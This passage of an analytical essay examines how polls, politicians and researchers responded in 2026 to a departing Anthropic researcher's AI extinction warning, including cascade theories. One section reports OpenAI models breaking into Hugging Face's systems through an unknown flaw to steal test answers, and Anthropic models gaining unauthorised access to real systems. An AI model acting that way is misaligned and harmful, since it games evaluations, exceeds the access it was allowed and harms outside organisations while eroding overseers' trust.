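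More people in the Quinnipiac poll were worried about humans using AI to do harm (52%) than about AI agents doing harm by themselves (33%), which was Coxon's main fear. Either his message had not changed most people's minds about the source of the danger, or many had heard "AI is dangerous" and supplied a more familiar reason, as Senator Richard Blumenthal did with Altman's remark in 2023.

Quinnipiac found that 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the companies' leaders, including 45% who had none. There is no earlier answer to the same question, so it is unclear how much of this distrust predated September. However, only 26% of Americans in a Politico poll that autumn called the warnings marketing.

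Support for action was also high, as it had been in 2023. Reuters reported that 55% thought slowing AI development would be good and 13% thought it would be bad. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. About half of Americans had already supported a pause on some AI research in April 2023, and 70% wanted a federal AI regulator that year, so a warning had limited room to raise support further.

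The posts' clearest effect on the public may have been to draw attention to the issue. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% said they had followed news about major AI companies calling for slower development and more oversight. By comparison, about half of Americans had heard at least some news of Frances Haugen's allegations when she testified about Facebook. The comparison is rough, and because the 2026 question mentioned companies rather than a departing researcher, respondents may have been thinking of Altman or Amodei.

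### What politicians said and did

Politicians responded much faster than public opinion did. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* collected reactions from the first day and a half. Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, accused the companies of a "blind race to build a death machine first". Representative Ted Lieu, also a Democrat, renewed his call for an AI kill switch. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican who had been one of the loudest advocates of beating China in AI, called the risks frightening and said the technology needed guardrails. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence.

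Cruz's reaction is the most informative of these because it went against his usual position. Several of the others already had a proposal and used the posts to promote it. Senator Bernie Sanders had called for a halt to new data centres and a ban on superintelligence before Coxon resigned. Representative Lori Trahan used the occasion to publicize the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would create federal oversight of advanced models. A vague warning is useful for this purpose because legislators with quite different bills can all cite it.

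Later in September, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligence, pause advanced AI development and create a federal AI department. The Senate held a hearing on 30 September, and New York City held one on 5 October. Hearings are weak evidence of influence, because politicians can hold them without agreeing on a remedy. Congress, for example, questioned Facebook within weeks of the 2021 disclosures but then passed no law.

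The ban had not become law by early December. Reason reported in "Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI..." (November 2026) that Casar had named a narrower measure, a ban on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. Transformer judged in "What the blue tsunami means for AI policy" (November 2026) that the midterm elections had made strong AI legislation much more likely, though President Trump would still have to sign it. Three months is a short time for a legislature, so the lack of a statute is still weak evidence about whether the warning will matter.

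### The break-ins, the companies and the election

Politicians had several reasons besides Coxon's warning to think about AI that September. On 21 July OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems to steal the answers to a test they were taking. The models had reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw. Hugging Face had noticed the intrusion, stopped it and told the police days before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible. About a week after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that its models had also gained unauthorised access to real systems.

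This event was fully checkable because the victim was a separate company with its own records, and it had reported the crime before it knew that an AI company was to blame. The break-in was directly relevant to Coxon's fear because the models had pursued a goal by means that nobody had authorised, though it did not show that a model could or would kill anyone.

The incident helped produce the warnings and is also a competing explanation for the response that followed. Nolan linked it to the July letter, which appeared a week later. Marks cited the hacks in his reply to Coxon, and Coxon told Axios that recent cyber incidents had made the danger evident. The response therefore cannot be credited entirely to either the warning or the incident.

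The timing helps a little to separate the effect of Coxon's posts from that of the break-in. Coxon posted seven weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, and the burst of statements from Congress came within two days of his posts. The posts therefore probably explain why politicians spoke that week, but the break-in better explains why they took the subject seriously. The break-in also gave officials such as California's attorney general something to investigate.

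A checkable event can also make a later vague warning look more powerful than it is. Suppose a listener puts the chance of grave danger at 10%, and a warning has a likelihood ratio of 1.2. On its own, the warning raises belief to about 12%. If news of a break-in, with a likelihood ratio of 3, has already raised belief to 25%, the same warning raises it to nearly 29%, an increase of about twice as many percentage points. Polls taken just before and after the warning would show a bigger effect in the second case, even though the warning is equally informative in both.

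Company leaders had also been issuing warnings all summer. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Anthropic called in June for a way to pause AI development worldwide, and that Altman said the Hugging Face incident had forced OpenAI to pause training. Altman also said OpenAI had helped shape the wording of the July letter. Just before Coxon resigned, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "extreme caution" was needed. People who told pollsters in late September that AI should slow down might have been agreeing with a chief executive rather than with Coxon.

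Meanwhile, Americans were angry about data centres for reasons unrelated to extinction. Lichtenberg noted that polls had turned against data centres in February and March 2026. By September, 77% of people in a Reuters/Ipsos survey were worried about rising electricity prices, and at least 71% in two other polls opposed a data centre in their area. The Republican governor of Texas and the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania had moved to pause or restrict construction that summer. A warning from inside Anthropic gave politicians already under pressure over electricity bills another reason to be seen confronting the industry.

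The election on 3 November gave every candidate another reason to comment quickly, but it is much weaker evidence that voters had changed their priorities. Transformer judged that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. A senator can respond to what voters are discussing in September even if those voters decide on other issues in November.

### Availability cascades

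A different explanation is that the warning became believable mainly because people kept encountering it. The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein use the term *availability cascade* for a chain reaction in which each repetition of a claim makes it seem more plausible, even without new evidence. People judge a danger partly by how easily it comes to mind, and repetition brings it to mind more easily. Lichtenberg suggested that this might explain why Coxon succeeded where more senior people had not.

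Part of the process can be rational. Suppose a technology is not dangerous, but people start out undecided and state their conclusions about it one after another. Each has a private piece of evidence that points the right way 60% of the time, and each hears what the earlier speakers concluded but not why.

1. The first speaker's evidence happens to be misleading, so this person says "dangerous".
2. The second speaker's evidence is misleading too, and this person agrees. The chance of two such errors in a row is 40% × 40%, or 16%.
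3. The third speaker's evidence points to safety, but it is one piece against two, so the third speaker also says "dangerous".
4. The fourth speaker can learn nothing from the third, who would have agreed in any case, and is therefore in the same position. So is everyone after that.

A million people may eventually agree, but their agreement contains only as much information as the first two pieces of evidence. Concern for reputation can have a similar effect. If colleagues are denouncing the danger two months before an election, a politician who doubts it may keep quiet or join them.

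As Lichtenberg stressed, a cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one. The theory therefore doesn't settle whether Coxon was right. It implies only that 169 million views are no better evidence of danger than Sharma's one million. It also leaves much room for luck, since a few well-connected accounts sharing a post in its first minutes can greatly affect how far it spreads. paddo reports that three accounts concerned with AI policy shared Coxon's post within 15 minutes.

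The behaviour of Anthropic's researchers fits the theory less well. Hubinger had direct knowledge of the company's alignment work and did not need a stranger's post to form a view. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, described the episode as a *preference cascade*, in which people who already hold a view privately say it publicly once they see others doing so. Public statements change quickly while private beliefs stay much the same. Hinton's warning and the 2023 statement on extinction had already made such admissions easier, so by 2026 researchers may have been less reluctant to speak than Mowshowitz's term suggests.

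The two accounts lead to different predictions about the public. If an availability cascade was under way, people who saw the warning repeatedly should have come to think AI more dangerous. Answers to the repeated Reuters/Ipsos and Quinnipiac questions changed little, which is evidence against a large effect of this kind in the first three weeks. A large effect is still possible, because neither repeated question was about extinction, the part of Coxon's message that people were repeating. A pollster could test for one by asking Quinnipiac's question about human survival again after news coverage has faded. A sharp fall from 73% would suggest that much of the concern had depended on hearing about the danger every day.
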